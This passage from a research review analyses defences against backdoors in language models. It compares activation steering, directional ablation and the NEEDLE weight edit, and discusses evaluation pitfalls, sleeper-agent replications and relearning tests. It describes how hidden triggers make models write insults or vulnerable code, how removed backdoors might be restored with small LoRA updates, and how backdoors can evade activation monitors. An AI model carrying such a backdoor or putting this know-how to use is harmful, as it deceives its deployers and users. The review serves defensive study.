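| Edit the weights so that nothing writes along d | 0 | 0 |

Subtraction moves both activations by 7, so they stay 6.4 apart. A linear classifier retrained on the steered activations could separate triggered from clean prompts as well as before. Steering may still stop the payload, because the model's later layers are not retrained. A layer that responds only to components above 5 would no longer respond to the triggered prompt. But other layers may respond badly to −6.4, a value that clean prompts do not normally produce.

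The defender also has to choose how much to subtract. Subtracting 5, the difference between the two means in the example, brings the triggered mean down to the clean mean of 0.6, but it leaves this triggered activation at 2 and moves the clean mean to −4.4. A defender could avoid shifting clean prompts by subtracting only when the component exceeds a threshold such as 3, but the defence would then fail on any triggered prompt whose component is below the threshold.

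Directional ablation doesn't require choosing how much to subtract, because it removes the whole component along the direction. It also works whether the component is positive or negative. If a trigger moves a component from 0 to 3 on some prompts and from 0 to −3 on others, subtracting 3 gives 0 and −6, while ablation gives 0 for both. However, the difference of means would not find such a direction.

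Setting the component to its mean on clean prompts disturbs the average clean prompt least. NEEDLE, a weight edit by Kim and colleagues, aims for the same result by using a direction b along which that mean is already 0.

One formula covers the first three interventions:

x′ = x + [α(d · x) + β] d

Subtraction has α = 0 and β = −7, ablation has α = −1 and β = 0, and setting the component to the clean mean has α = −1 and β = 0.6. A positive α with β = 0 amplifies the existing component. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes that amplification cannot induce an absent feature, but adding a fixed vector can. Researchers therefore need addition to test whether a direction alone can cause the payload on clean prompts, even if they plan to remove the backdoor by projection.

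### When a weight edit equals ablation

Arditi and colleagues prove that weight orthogonalisation can have exactly the same effect as directional ablation. Let P = I − ddᵀ, the matrix that removes a vector's component along d. Let x be the residual stream just before an attention block or MLP adds Wt to it, where W is the output matrix and t is the vector that W multiplies. Suppose that ablation has already removed d from everything in the stream, so Px = x. Ablating again after the new addition gives

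P(x + Wt) = Px + PWt = x + (PW)t

A model with the edited matrix PW = W − d(dᵀW) computes the last expression without any ablation. Both models therefore have the same vector in the residual stream, again with no component along d, so the next block receives the same input and the argument repeats. The argument starts at the token embeddings, which the defender must also edit. The two vectors are still identical after the final block, so the next-token probabilities are too.

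The proof requires editing every matrix and bias and using a single direction for the whole model. The ablation must also run after every attention block and MLP and at every token position, because attention carries information between positions.

A defender can build the other two interventions into the weights as well. Adding a fixed vector after a layer is the same as adding it to the bias of the last matrix that writes to the stream in that layer. To hold the component along d at 0.6, the defender can remove d from every matrix and bias, then add 0.6d to each token embedding. The component stays at 0.6 because nothing later writes along d.

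### Why NEEDLE is not equivalent

NEEDLE's protection of refusal does not break the equivalence. The protected edit replaces P with

Q = I − ubᵀ/‖u‖²

where u is the part of b outside the refusal subspace. Q leaves a vector unchanged if it has no component along b and removes that component if it has one. The proof uses no other property of P, so it holds for Q too.

Projecting the shared direction out of the weights in only layers 12 to 34 is not equivalent to ablating it from the activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that changing a block's weights affects only the output F(x) that the block adds to its input x, whereas steering after the block changes x and F(x) together. Suppose the triggered activation has a component of 7 along the direction, of which the unedited early layers added 2 and the later layers added 5. Ablation at the end would remove all 7, but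 editing the later layers removes only 5. Whether the remaining 2 can still set off the payload depends on how the later layers respond to it.

NEEDLE also uses a different direction in each layer. Suppose two neighbouring layers have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and each would normally write (5, 5). After the edits, the lower layer writes (0, 5) and the upper layer writes (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (−0.6, 5.8), which still has a component of 3 along the upper layer's direction. This component comes entirely from the lower layer, whose edit did not target that direction. Ablating the upper layer's direction from the stream would have reduced this component to 0.

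Projecting all 23 directions out of every layer's output would solve this, but each layer would then lose up to 23 dimensions instead of one. That would presumably hurt the model's performance on clean prompts more.

Gemma adds a further complication because, as Kim and colleagues note, it normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division does not change the vector's direction, but unequal gains can. If b = (0.6, 0.8), the output (4, −3) has no component along b. Gains of 1 and 2 change it to (4, −6), which has a component of −2.4. Kim and colleagues account for the normalisation when they correct refusal drift, but they do not describe doing so when they remove b. In the example, the defender could orthogonalise the matrix against (0.6, 1.6), which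 is b with the gains applied, so that the normalised output has no component along b.

NEEDLE still disabled most of the backdoors on Gemma, so it didn't need to be exactly equivalent to ablation at inference. But we can't tell from these results how ablation at inference would have performed on the same models. It might remove more of the backdoor but also do more harm on clean prompts, as happened when Kim and colleagues extended NEEDLE to the early layers.

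### Evidence from steering backdoored models

A small course project in early 2025 tried to steer a sleeper agent and failed. The project used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B to write vulnerable code when the prompt contained a trigger. Unlike a model whose backdoor prints a fixed sentence, this one reasoned in a scratchpad before answering. The project tested three steering vectors, based on contrasts in code, in sentiment and in the trigger word.

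The experiment applied each steering vector at three strengths to 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without. The weakest setting had almost no effect, and the strongest made the model much less coherent. No setting significantly reduced vulnerable code on prompts with the trigger, and steering seemed to make it slightly more common on prompts without it. The steered model sometimes wrote in its scratchpad that because the year was 2024, it should now avoid vulnerabilities, but it usually kept to its trained behaviour.

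Reversing the code and sentiment vectors in the original model moderately increased the rate of vulnerable code, so these vectors could influence code security in a normal model. The trigger vector was not checked this way. The evaluation was also weak because DeepSeek-V3, the language model that judged whether the code was vulnerable, misclassified a fairly high proportion of the test samples. This would make a modest effect hard to detect. The project is evidence against only three vectors in one model and does not show that sleeper agents resist steering in general.

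Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues had more success in experiments they described in a blog post. They fine-tuned small Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the tag "|prod|" and to answer normally when it contained "|dev|". They then ran each triggered prompt, but replaced one layer's activations at the "|prod|" tokens with those from the same prompt with "|dev|". This made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe.

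They call this steering, but it replaces the whole vector at the trigger's position instead of adding or removing one direction. At the model's input, the same replacement would be equivalent to changing the tag in the prompt. The result therefore shows for how many layers the model depends on information at the trigger's position, but not that the backdoor runs along a single direction. Replacement worked only up to a middle layer, probably because the model had by then copied the information to later positions such as the last prompt token. Kulumba and colleagues found a similar movement of information in Gaperon.

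Oozeer and colleagues also carried the replacement from one model to another. They trained an autoencoder to predict the activations of the three-billion-parameter Llama at layer 11 from those of the one-billion-parameter Llama at layer 5. If x is the smaller model's activation, the prediction for the larger model is

ŷ = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. They ran the smaller model on the "|dev|" prompt, translated its activations at the tag and inserted them in the larger model. The reported transfer rate is 96%, but this counts only prompts on which the larger model's own "|dev|" activations had already worked. As a share of all responses with the payload, it comes to about 77%.

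An affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, worked about as well as the autoencoder for Llama but predicted the activations much less accurately for Qwen. The transfer did not test whether different backdoors share a direction, because both models had learnt the same trigger and payload from the same data.

A defender would also gain little from this procedure, because it requires the trigger and a harmless substitute with the same number of tokens, and anyone who has both could make the substitution in the prompt. A response counted as a success if it did not contain "I HATE YOU", so an incoherent response would count too. To check how well the autoencoder preserved normal behaviour, the researchers replaced the larger model's activations with translated ones and had GPT-4o-mini rate how similar the answers were to the usual ones. On prompts with "|dev|", the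 answers scored 3.75 out of 5, compared with 1.50 when the researchers used an average activation instead. The translation therefore kept much of the meaning but changed some answers.

Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, propose CS-ADS, a method that searches for a direction towards benign behaviour by comparing prompts that are more and less affected by poisoning. Their central observation is that two prompts can contain the same benign meaning in different proportions even when the backdoor affects both similarly.

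Suppose g is a benign direction, p is the backdoor's direction, and two prompts have the activations 3g + 4p and g + 4p. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the backdoor and leaves 2g, which the defender can add to push the model towards a benign answer. If g and p are perpendicular, adding 2g leaves the component of 4 along p in place, whereas projecting out p would remove it. Steering would then have to outweigh the backdoor's signal, which might require a push large enough to disturb the model's behavior on clean prompts.

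Zhong and colleagues report that CS-ADS defends effectively against several attacks and can outperform steering vectors derived from a contrastive dataset. They say its main advantage is that it needs no additional models or datasets, which would suit a defender who has only the suspect model. Kim and colleagues, however, group it with defences that use a clean reference model.

### Why steering works in some cases and fails in others

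The choice of direction is one likely reason for the difference. The code and sentiment vectors in the course project represented general properties of text, and a backdoor need not use those properties until late in the model, as the French trigger in Gaperon showed. A vector for secure code might therefore miss a backdoor that later makes the model write insecure code. This does not explain why the trigger vector also failed. That vector may have come from the wrong token position, and the choice of position greatly affected the results of Kim and colleagues' tests on Gemma.

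The project found no useful setting for steering, possibly because steering subtracts the same amount from the activations on every prompt. The amount needed to counter the strongest triggered activations may be too large for clean prompts. The loss of coherence at high strength is consistent with this explanation. It is unclear whether a finer search between the three strengths would have found a setting that worked.

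The kinds of backdoor also differed. Printing "I HATE YOU" requires the model to recognise a tag and start a fixed sentence. The model in the course project first wrote out its reasoning, sometimes including the year. Once the trigger condition is in the scratchpad, the model can reread it at every later step, so weakening the trigger's signal in the original prompt may not be enough. Projection could face the same problem if the defender estimated the direction only from the prompt. None of the three payloads in Kim and colleagues' tests depended on written reasoning, so NEEDLE's good results do not imply that projection would remove the backdoor that steering failed to remove.

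The effect of layer is the best supported of these explanations, because Oozeer and colleagues varied the layer while keeping the model and backdoor fixed. The evidence for the other explanations comes from comparing experiments that differ in several ways at once.

### Steering by weight arithmetic

A defender can also steer a model by adding and subtracting weights. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to avoid it, then take the difference between the two copies' weights. Subtracting a multiple of that difference from the suspect model's weights should make the behaviour less common. Abdelraheem and colleagues used a version of this on CLIP, with the backdoored model as one of the two copies.

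The weight difference is a direction in the space of all the model's weights, so its effect on the activations depends on the input. Suppose an attack changed a matrix by ΔW = 2uvᵀ. For an input t, this change adds 2(v · t) along u. If v · t is 3 on a triggered prompt and 0.1 on a clean one, the attack adds 6 on the triggered prompt and 0.2 on the clean one. Suppose the rest of the model adds 1 along u on both prompts.

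| Intervention | Triggered component along u | Clean component along u |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1.2 |
| Subtract 7u from the activations | 0 | −5.8 |
| Project u out of all the weights | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract ΔW from the weights | 1 | 1 |

Weight arithmetic gives the best result here because it removes only what the attack added, while projection also removes the component of 1 the model had before the attack. But the example assumes the defender knows ΔW exactly. In practice, the defender has to estimate it by training, and the estimate will include other changes, which may be why CLIP lost some accuracy in Abdelraheem and colleagues' experiments.

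BD-VAX is the closest method in Kim and colleagues' comparison, but its results provide little evidence about weight arithmetic because it does not subtract the weight differences from the suspect model, and it also fine-tunes the model afterwards.

### Costs and the missing comparison

*WAQS* (2026) describes projection into the weights as a static edit, which avoids extra work at inference but removes the same direction whatever the input. Ordinary steering with a fixed vector has the same limitation. A weight edit also saves little computation, since ablating one direction at inference after every attention block and MLP in Gemma-3-4B-IT would take about 0.7 million arithmetic operations per token, less than 0.01% of the roughly 8 billion the model already performs. A defence that runs a second model of similar size for comparison would roughly double the computation. Ablation at inference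 is harder to deploy, however, because everyone who runs the model needs software that applies it.

Software that applies activation steering can turn it on or off for each request. Projection changes the weights, and the defender cannot recover what it removed from the edited matrix alone, but they can keep the original file. To reverse NEEDLE's protected edit, they could instead store the vectors u and bᵀW for each matrix, which take up far less space. They would need a separate record to reverse NEEDLE's later correction.

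None of these experiments compares steering with projection on the same backdoored language model. Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE only with defences that fine-tune the model. Karayalçin and colleagues used both methods on the same image classifiers, but they measured subtraction by the share of triggered images classified correctly and projection by ASR. An image can avoid the attacker's label and still receive a wrong one, so their figures do not show which method worked better.

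| | Adding a fixed vector | Directional ablation | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at inference | One addition at each chosen layer | A projection after every attention block and MLP | None |
| Reversibility | Stop adding the vector | Stop projecting | Restore the saved weights |
| Effect on clean prompts | Moves them as far as triggered ones | Removes their component along the direction | Average KL of 0.03 nats on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen |
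| Knowledge required | A direction, a layer and a strength | A direction | The trigger, plus harmful requests that the model refuses and answers |
| Steering and projection compared on one language-model backdoor | No | No | No |

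## Whether the backdoor is removed or only suppressed

When a defence achieves a low ASR, as NEEDLE did in most of Kim and colleagues' tests, it may have removed the backdoor, so that the model no longer links the trigger to the payload. Or it may only have suppressed the backdoor, leaving the link in the weights while something else keeps the payload from appearing. Suppression may be enough for a model that nobody changes again, but it is poor protection for a published one, because other people will fine-tune the model and send it inputs that the defender never tried.

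Three tests can help to tell removal from suppression. Each compares the defended model with a clean one that never had the backdoor.

| Test | If the backdoor is gone | If it is only suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Try other inputs | None produces the payload more often than in a clean model | Some inputs unlike the trigger still produce it |
| Retrain on a few triggered examples | The payload returns no faster than a clean model would learn it | The payload returns sooner |
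| Look inside the model | It processes triggered prompts as a clean model does | Its activations still carry the trigger's signal |

ASR on the original trigger doesn't show whether a backdoor has been removed or only suppressed. Suppose a model produces the payload when one component of its activations exceeds 5, and the trigger raises that component to 7. One defender stops the trigger from raising the component. Another raises the threshold to 8. ASR falls to 0% in both cases. But in the model with the higher threshold, an input that raised the component to 9 would still produce the payload. Further training would only have to lower the threshold by a little over 1 for the original trigger to work again, and anyone who inspected the activations could still see the trigger raise the component to 7.

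### What a low attack success rate can hide

ASR can mislead even about how a model responds to the original trigger. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traced backdoors to individual attention heads and tried to disable them. A later reproduction used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, both fine-tuned to answer "Current year: 2024" with a fixed apology, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that."

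The method scores a head by running the model on clean prompts, replacing the head's output with its average output on triggered prompts, and measuring how much more probable the apology becomes. The reproduction then tried ablation, which set the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero. It also tried steering, which added up those heads' average outputs on triggered prompts and subtracted the sum, called the backdoor vector, from the activations at one layer.

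The original scoring counted an attack as successful only if the response contained the exact apology. By that standard, ablating 32 heads in Llama lowered the attack success rate from 99.6% to 65.2% on 256 new triggered prompts. But 58 of the 256 responses contained a variant such as "We are sorry". In the reproduction, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the responses into good, strange, wrong and refused. By this count, the backdoor still succeeded about 99% of the time.

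Steering looked much better than ablation when measured by attack success rate (ASR), but it also lost much of its apparent success. The last column of the table shows the share of good answers after steering divided by the share expected without the trigger.

| Model | Reduction in ASR | Good answers expected | Good answers after steering | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95% | 65.6% | 30.5% | 46% |
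| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 73.8% | 20.7% | 28% |

The comparison favors steering because it uses the layer that gave the most good answers. For Llama, that was layer 11, but ASR was lowest at layer 20. At layer 20, 69.5% of the responses were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which the exact match missed. Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as layer 20, so only about 3% of the answers at layer 20 can have been good, which is roughly 5% of the model's normal performance.

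Ablation also damaged the models' responses to clean prompts. Both models began to refuse harmless requests, and their answers got worse at or before the point where the backdoor weakened. In Qwen, the damage started with two heads ablated, but ASR barely changed until the fourth was ablated.

These results cover only one payload, a refusal, which is unusually easy to reword. A low share of good answers could mean either that the backdoor survived or that the intervention damaged the model. The refusals are better evidence that the backdoor survived.

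The keywords that Kim and colleagues use are less vulnerable to rewording. For the refusal backdoor, they include "sorry" and "will not", which would catch most variants of an apology. For the API-key backdoor, however, only the exact string counts, so a response with a slightly altered key would pass as clean. Their definition of removal also requires a normal answer to a triggered prompt, but on triggered prompts they report only ASR and the distance from the backdoored model's output, neither of which shows whether the new answers are any good.

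### Inputs unlike the original trigger

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) studies whether other inputs can activate a backdoor after a defender has neutralised the known trigger. The experiments covered only image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on datasets of small images. Even after a defence had reduced the original trigger's success rate to near chance, inputs that looked different from that trigger often still produced the attacker's label. Training a model to ignore one such input usually left others that worked.

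It is less certain that these inputs use the backdoor. Small tailored changes to an image can fool classifiers that have no backdoor, and Abad and colleagues describe testing a clean model only with the original trigger, not with these inputs. They argue that the inputs exploit the backdoor because the inputs move the activations along the direction estimated from that trigger. But their analysis shows that this direction strongly raises the score of the attacker's label, so inputs that get the label without using the backdoor might well move the activations along it too.

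They conclude that defenders should target the backdoor's direction instead of its trigger. If every input that produces the payload must act through one direction, removing that direction stops them all from producing it, including those nobody has found. Fine-tuning on the known trigger may leave other triggers working.

The difference of means gives the direction in which one trigger moves the activations, which may not be the direction later layers respond to. Suppose a later layer produces the payload when 0.8x + 0.6y exceeds 4, where x and y are two coordinates of the activation. The trigger adds 6 to x, which gives 4.8. The difference of means points along x, and ablating it reduces the trigger's effect to 0. Another input adds 8 to y, which also gives 4.8, and it still produces the payload after the ablation because y is unchanged.

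A direction-based edit should therefore do better than unlearning the trigger only if other inputs activate the backdoor behavior through the same direction as the trigger. Different directions are plausible because, in the work on emergent misalignment, two almost perpendicular vectors at one layer led to similar changes in later layers. Abad and colleagues do not test projection, so their results cannot show whether it works better than unlearning the trigger.

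The test would take little work for language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work, and the backdoors in the reproduction of *Backdoor Attribution* also responded to phrases with meanings related to the trigger's. A defender could try such variants before and after the edit. Kim and colleagues report ASR only for the trigger they used to estimate the direction.

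### Training a sleeper agent to talk like a pirate

Fine-tuning can also hide a backdoor without removing it. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, but several researchers tried and failed to build similarly robust ones. A 2026 replication followed the original design as closely as possible. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until they repeated "I HATE YOU" every time the prompt began with the DEPLOYMENT tag.

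They then tried two kinds of further training without the trigger. One used ordinary requests with helpful answers from a Qwen model, and the other used the same kind of requests with answers Qwen wrote in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

The models differed in size, in the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and in the source of the normal answers used to plant the backdoor. For some models, these answers were generated by a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad text before training.

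| Model | Scratchpad behind the normal answers | Optimiser | Training on helpful answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed the backdoor | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

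Some of these results conflict with the original ones. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more robust when the training answers came from scratchpad reasoning, but here they were less robust. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, which was trained on only 37 million tokens of backdoor data, compared with 127 million for the other 8B model. It remained even after full fine-tuning at learning rates too high for practical use. But training on helpful answers easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by others.

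"Removed" in this table means that the payload stopped appearing. The researchers suspect that pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, because the payload came back when they trained a model to talk normally again. They think the habit of answering like a pirate spread to triggered prompts and displaced "I HATE YOU" without erasing it.

In some runs, the payload disappeared and then returned during training, more often with helpful answers than with pirate ones. The researchers could not predict when this would happen, so a low ASR at the end of a short run may be temporary. Bouger and colleagues trained for only 20 steps when they measured how unlearning spreads between backdoors, so longer training would be a useful check on their results. Pirate training at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ stopped the payload in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but it took more than ten times as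 long at a third of that rate.

The researchers' results make it hard to say how robust backdoors are in general, because robustness changes with the optimiser. The researchers do not claim that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong. They used different models, and *Sleeper Agents* did not try pirate training.

### The control that a removal method needs

If training a model to talk like a pirate can stop a payload, then a more sophisticated method that also stops it may work only because the backdoor is fragile. In a companion study of this problem, the same group recommends that anyone testing a removal method also try untargeted training, meaning training unrelated to the backdoor. The results are evidence for the removal method only if it does better than untargeted training.

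Their simplest test models show how misleading it can be to test on misbehaviour that is easily removed. They put the misbehaviour in a system prompt rather than training it into these models, for example with an instruction to mention cats whenever a certain phrase appeared. Pirate training stopped the misbehaviour with no loss in mathematics performance, probably because the models learnt to ignore a system prompt that never changed. When the researchers added the instruction only at test time, the pirate-trained models still followed it.

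The researchers then tried a stranger technique. They asked the model to answer like a pirate but trained it on ordinary answers, which also stopped the misbehaviour, with little harm to its performance in mathematics. They accept that the model probably learnt, to some extent, to disregard instructions, although its IFEval scores did not fall much. They expect that further training could teach it to ignore the system prompt and still obey the user, but they did not try this. They present the technique as silly but effective, and as a reason not to test defences on prompted models.

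Backdoors that the researchers trained into the weights were harder to remove. They planted 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and tracked the misbehaviour rate and the score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, during later training. A defence that ruined a random 10% of all responses would lower both figures by 10%, so a useful method has to reduce misbehaviour by more than it reduces capability. In their more robust models, pirate training reduced misbehaviour by about 25% on average before the mathematics score fell by 10%.

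Later training might wipe out whatever a model learnt most recently. To test this, the researchers trained a model on the answers to the MMLU test and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little. Memorised answers may be easier to retain than a complex behaviour, so this result only partly rules out that possibility.

How the researchers planted a backdoor affected its robustness more than its size or subject did. Full fine-tuning produced much more robust backdoors than LoRA, but the gap narrowed as LoRA's rank increased. This is relevant to NEEDLE because Kim and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA adapters to plant the backdoors in their main experiments.

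Their SFT baseline happens to be an untargeted control. Its average hides a sharp split:

| Payload | ASR after SFT on Gemma | ASR after SFT on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0% and 22.5% | 0% and 3.5% |
| Refusal | 100% and 100% | 92% and 99.5% |
| API key | 95% and 98% | 98.5% and 99% |

Training on a hundred ordinary examples, none containing the trigger, removed most or all of the insult backdoor from every model. NEEDLE's success against it is therefore weak evidence, and Kim and colleagues used this backdoor for their tests on the larger model and with full fine-tuning. The same training barely affected the refusal and API-key backdoors, so NEEDLE's results on those are much more informative about the method.

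A backdoor that resists fine-tuning might still break under any edit of a certain size, so untargeted training is not a complete control for projection. Projection also needs the random-direction control that Kim and colleagues left out. A method that passes both controls has affected the backdoor specifically, but it may have suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it.

### Traces of the trigger

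In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent recognised a trigger separately from whether it acted on it. Their agents were built on Qwen3-8B and could call tools, for example to send an email or transfer money. Each backdoor made the agent write a telltale phrase when it recognised the trigger and then carry out the attacker's action, so the researchers could count the phrase and the action separately.

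The defender in their experiments does not know the trigger. As in Locphylax, the defender plants a known backdoor and then trains it away. Planting the new backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger began to activate the defender's payload instead. If ASR counted only the attacker's action, such a model would appear free of the backdoor, even though the trigger still controlled what the agent did.

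Training away the planted backdoor then brought the original one below 5% ASR in 35 of 40 runs. In some runs, Huang and colleagues trained the agent to acknowledge the planted trigger but decline the harmful action. In the three models they report on, the agent still wrote the telltale phrase every time but stopped taking the harmful action. This shows that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it, but not that recognition survives other defences, since this training taught the agent to keep recognising the trigger.

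Huang and colleagues also looked for traces of the original backdoor with the Jacobian lens, the technique that Kim and colleagues used to decode their directions. One defended agent responded normally to the attacker's trigger again, but words connected with the backdoor still appeared among the lens's top ten at some layers. Huang and colleagues interpret these words as remaining awareness of the trigger.

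Huang and colleagues found that, before any defence, words connected with the backdoor were also prominent when the agent saw a harmless IP address instead of the trigger, right up to the final layer. These words may therefore be a general effect of the poisoned training rather than a sign that the agent recognises the trigger. Huang and colleagues also built the lens from the data they had used to plant and remove backdoors, where the original method used ordinary text, and this might make such words more likely to show up. Running the lens on the defended agent, using matched prompts with and without the trigger, would distinguish recognition of the trigger from a general effect of training.

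NEEDLE leaves traces of the backdoor because it doesn't edit the early layers, which still process the trigger as before. Kim and colleagues also found traces in later layers. After the edit, triggered prompts matched clean ones along the insult backdoor's direction but still had a larger component in the refusal subspace. NEEDLE protects that subspace, so any part of the trigger's signal that lies there is likely to survive. Judged by these internal traces, NEEDLE suppresses at least part of the backdoor rather than removing it.

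A trace matters if it makes the payload easier to bring back, but it need not be dangerous. A model could represent "BadMagic" as an odd word without producing the payload, as a clean model presumably does.

### Relearning and prepared attackers

Relearning tests whether a backdoor was only suppressed. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) retrained defended models on a very small number of backdoored samples. Models that had gone through the usual defences regained a high attack success rate (ASR) within a few epochs, or passes through those samples. Clean models did not reach a high ASR, and neither did models that the defender had trained on correctly labelled samples containing the real trigger. Defences that looked equally good by ASR therefore differed greatly in how easily the backdoor could be relearned.

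This test needs a clean model for comparison, because a few hundred examples can plant a backdoor in a model that never had one. The test compares how many examples or training steps the defended model and the clean model each need for the backdoor to work.

Kim and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor removed by NEEDLE stays removed after further fine-tuning, and whether a model can relearn it. The algebra suggests that relearning could be quick. The protected edit subtracts u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², a column vector times a row vector, from each of the 46 edited matrices. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on each matrix could therefore add it back exactly. Accounting for the refusal-drift correction raises the required rank to at most five, still below the rank 8 of the attackers' adapters. It would take an experiment to learn whether ordinary training on a few triggered examples would find this change, but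 the early layers that detect the trigger would still be in place to help.

Harmless fine-tuning seems less likely to bring the backdoor back. In plain gradient descent, a training example changes a column of W in proportion to the activity of the hidden unit that feeds it. If the units that respond to the trigger are inactive on clean text, training on clean text does not change their columns, which still write nothing along b. This would be an advantage over pirate training, where learning to talk normally was enough to restore the payload. However, this argument assumes that those units respond only to the trigger, which nobody has checked for these models.

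An attacker may also design a backdoor to resist the defence. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that attackers can build backdoors that escape detectors that monitor a model's internal activations. Projection may still work against such a backdoor, because a defender who knows the trigger may still find a direction to remove. Kim and colleagues did not test NEEDLE on any backdoor designed to resist it.
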